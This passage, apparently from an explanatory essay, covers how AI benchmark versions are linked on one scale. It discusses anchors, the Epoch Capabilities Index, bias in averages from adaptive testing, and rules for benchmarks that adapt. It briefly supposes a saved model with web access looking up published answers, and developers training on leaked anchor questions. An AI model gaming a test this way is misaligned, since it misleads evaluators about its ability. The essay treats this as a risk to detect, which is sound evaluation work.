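Fixing the unit of the scale takes more anchors than fixing its position. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976, which suggests that a unit is about the same size on both tests. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and with raw percentages the slope was 1.31. Detecting a 10% difference in the unit would take about 23 to 31 shared models. The paper recommends choosing anchors in advance, from different model families and across the whole range of scores,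 instead of using whichever models happen to have taken both tests.

Companies can also withdraw old models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay graders, lost access to one model version partway through. It also found that an upgrade within the same model family could shift grades by up to 13% of the scale. Scores from a benchmark that uses an AI judge can therefore stop being comparable with earlier ones, even if the questions and old models are still available. The remedy is to have each new judge grade a fixed set of saved answers. In this study, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

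An anchor can also come from outside the test. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need. Two versions of a test with no tasks or models in common could be compared through human time if a given human time meant the same difficulty for AI in both. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. Human time tracks difficulty fairly well overall, but difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate because METR couldn't get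 valid timings.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the largest attempt to link AI tests to one another, treats whole benchmarks as if they were questions. It collects 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which plays the role of discrimination. Few of the models had scores on the same set of benchmarks, but each had scores on at least four, and the overlaps place the oldest and newest models on one scale.

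Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index that grew out of this work and now covers 41 benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale's position and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

The same gain on the index can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, a model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. Old benchmarks like these can barely separate the best current models, so the top of the scale depends on newer, harder ones.

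Epoch AI knows least about the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated it, because few models had done well on these benchmarks and scores near zero are consistent with a wide range of difficulties. Epoch AI refits all the scores together as new evidence comes in, so a model's value on the index can change even when nobody has tested it again.

Epoch also recently changed the statistical method to one meant to give better estimates of uncertainty (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method can't use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. A perfect score on a short test becomes log-odds of 6.9, whereas replacing it with 99% would have given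 4.6, and it's impossible to tell from the data which is closer to the truth.

Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. No single benchmark could have shown this, because models reach the top scores too quickly. However, the trend's reliability depends on the results that link the benchmarks. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*.

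### Averages from adaptive data

Some adaptive tests do not use an item response model. Their operators may try several kinds of task, give some kinds more attempts because of early results, and then report a simple average for each kind. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that such averages tend to be too low when the procedure favors the kinds of task with good results so far.

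Suppose a red team has two attacks, X and Y, and each works half the time. The team tries each once and then makes a third attempt with whichever did better, choosing X if they are tied.

| First try of X | First try of Y | Third attempt | Chance of this case | Expected average for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Either | X | 50% | 75% |
| Fails | Fails | X | 25% | 25% |
| Fails | Works | Y | 25% | 0% |

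The expected average for X is 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%. If X starts with a lucky success, the team tries it again and the average tends to come back down. If X starts with an unlucky failure, the team may drop it, and its average stays low. Y's average has the same bias.

As in the coin-flip example from the hot-hand debate, the distortion comes from averaging over teams, which gives a team with one try the same weight as a team with two.

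The proof assumes that better results for an option never make the procedure less likely to choose it, and that the results of an option it doesn't choose don't affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, the first assumption is enough. The bias reverses if a test writer keeps returning to the topics that a model fails. A topic on which the model got lucky drops out early with a high score, so the average success rate on each topic comes out too high.

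One remedy is to make two attempts each time, use the first to decide what to try next, and average only the second. That removes the bias but leaves half of the data out of the average. Nie and colleagues also developed a method that estimates the true rate from how likely the observed results were, given the choices the procedure made. It reduced bias and overall error in their experiments.

Computerized adaptive tests mostly avoid the problem because they estimate ability from the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded answers at each possible ability level. The probability of the whole record also includes the chance that the program would choose those questions. If the program chose them using only the answers already recorded, that chance is the same at every ability level. It therefore doesn't affect which ability level fits best, so analysts can use the same formula as for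 a fixed test.

This doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate from a few answers. In the red-team example, the plain average is the rate with the highest likelihood, and it is still too low. But an adaptive test keeps testing a model that starts badly, using easier questions, and combines all the answers into a single estimate. An unlucky start therefore matters less as the number of answers grows.

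The likelihood argument fails when the choice of questions depends on information that was not recorded. Suppose a test writer tries five questions on a model and saves only the result for the one it gets wrong. The analyst would take that failure as evidence of low ability or a hard question, even though the writer kept the result because it was a failure. If all five results were recorded, the analyst could use the ordinary formula.

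A program that keeps choosing the questions with the highest estimated discrimination will also favor those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance during calibration. Its ability estimate will then appear more precise than it is, and the program may stop the test too early.

### When the assumptions fail

Putting models on one scale assumes that they differ in a single ability, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Several Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted one ability across all six of their benchmarks than when they fitted a separate ability for each.

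Uneven skill matters most when it affects an anchor. Suppose the anchor model is one unit better at programming than at everything else, and the new version of a test consists entirely of programming. The anchor does well, which makes the new questions look one unit easier than they are. Every new model without the same specialty then gets an ability estimate one unit too low. Using anchors from several developers reduces this risk, as long as the anchors don't share strengths.

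A question can also be easier for one family of models than for another of equal overall ability, perhaps because one developer had similar questions in its training data. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes a way to select questions for which this difference is small. The method divides the developers into two halves, uses one half's models to choose the questions, and scores only the other half's models on them, so no developer's results can influence which questions its own models are scored on. The paper calls the chosen questions anchors, but they don't link versions of a test.

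Leaked anchors are probably a bigger danger, because developers have a reason to train on them. Suppose the new model in the earlier example is two units better than the old one, but has seen the anchor questions in training and gains another unit on those alone. The link then puts its ability at 3. Since it gets half of the new questions right, they also appear to have a difficulty of 3, and the error carries over to every other model that takes the new test.

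Rerunning the old model would expose the leak, because it would score 12% on the new questions, as their true difficulty of 2 implies, rather than the 5% expected at difficulty 3. A saved model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet, but with web access it could still look up published answers. Using both kinds of anchor lets evaluators check each against the other.

Epoch AI warns that developers can also inflate scores without seeing the questions, by optimizing for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively. If so, the gap between open and closed models could be larger than the index indicates.

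### Rules for benchmarks that adapt

A benchmark can keep getting harder and still measure progress if its builders plan the links between versions before they need them.

- Keep a few hundred anchor questions secret, spread over the whole range of difficulty, and don't use results on them to decide what to write next. A model that runs on its developer's servers reveals every question to the developer, so builders should replace some anchors each round. The new ones need at least one round alongside the old ones before they can take over.
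- Run old models on every new version, with the same tools and settings as before. The most useful ones get between about 10% and 90% of the new questions right. They should come from several developers, and some should have downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw.
- Record which version of the task writer produced each task, whether the writer is a person using AI or a model working alone. When the writer changes, give a saved model tasks from both the old and new versions. If its log-odds of success are one unit lower on the new writer's tasks, they are about one unit harder. The same goes for the judge, which should regrade a fixed set of old answers whenever its version changes.
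- Reserve a random share of each round for tasks chosen without regard to past results, from a pool defined in advance. With 200 such tasks, the standard error of the success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. These tasks also give an independent check on the item response model, which should predict how many of them each AI model gets right.
- Save every task the filter rejected and every attempt that led to a rejection.
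- Publish the uncertainty of the link along with the scores. If the new model leads the old one by 0.5 units and the link has a standard error of 0.4, the test hasn't shown that it is better, however many new questions it answered.
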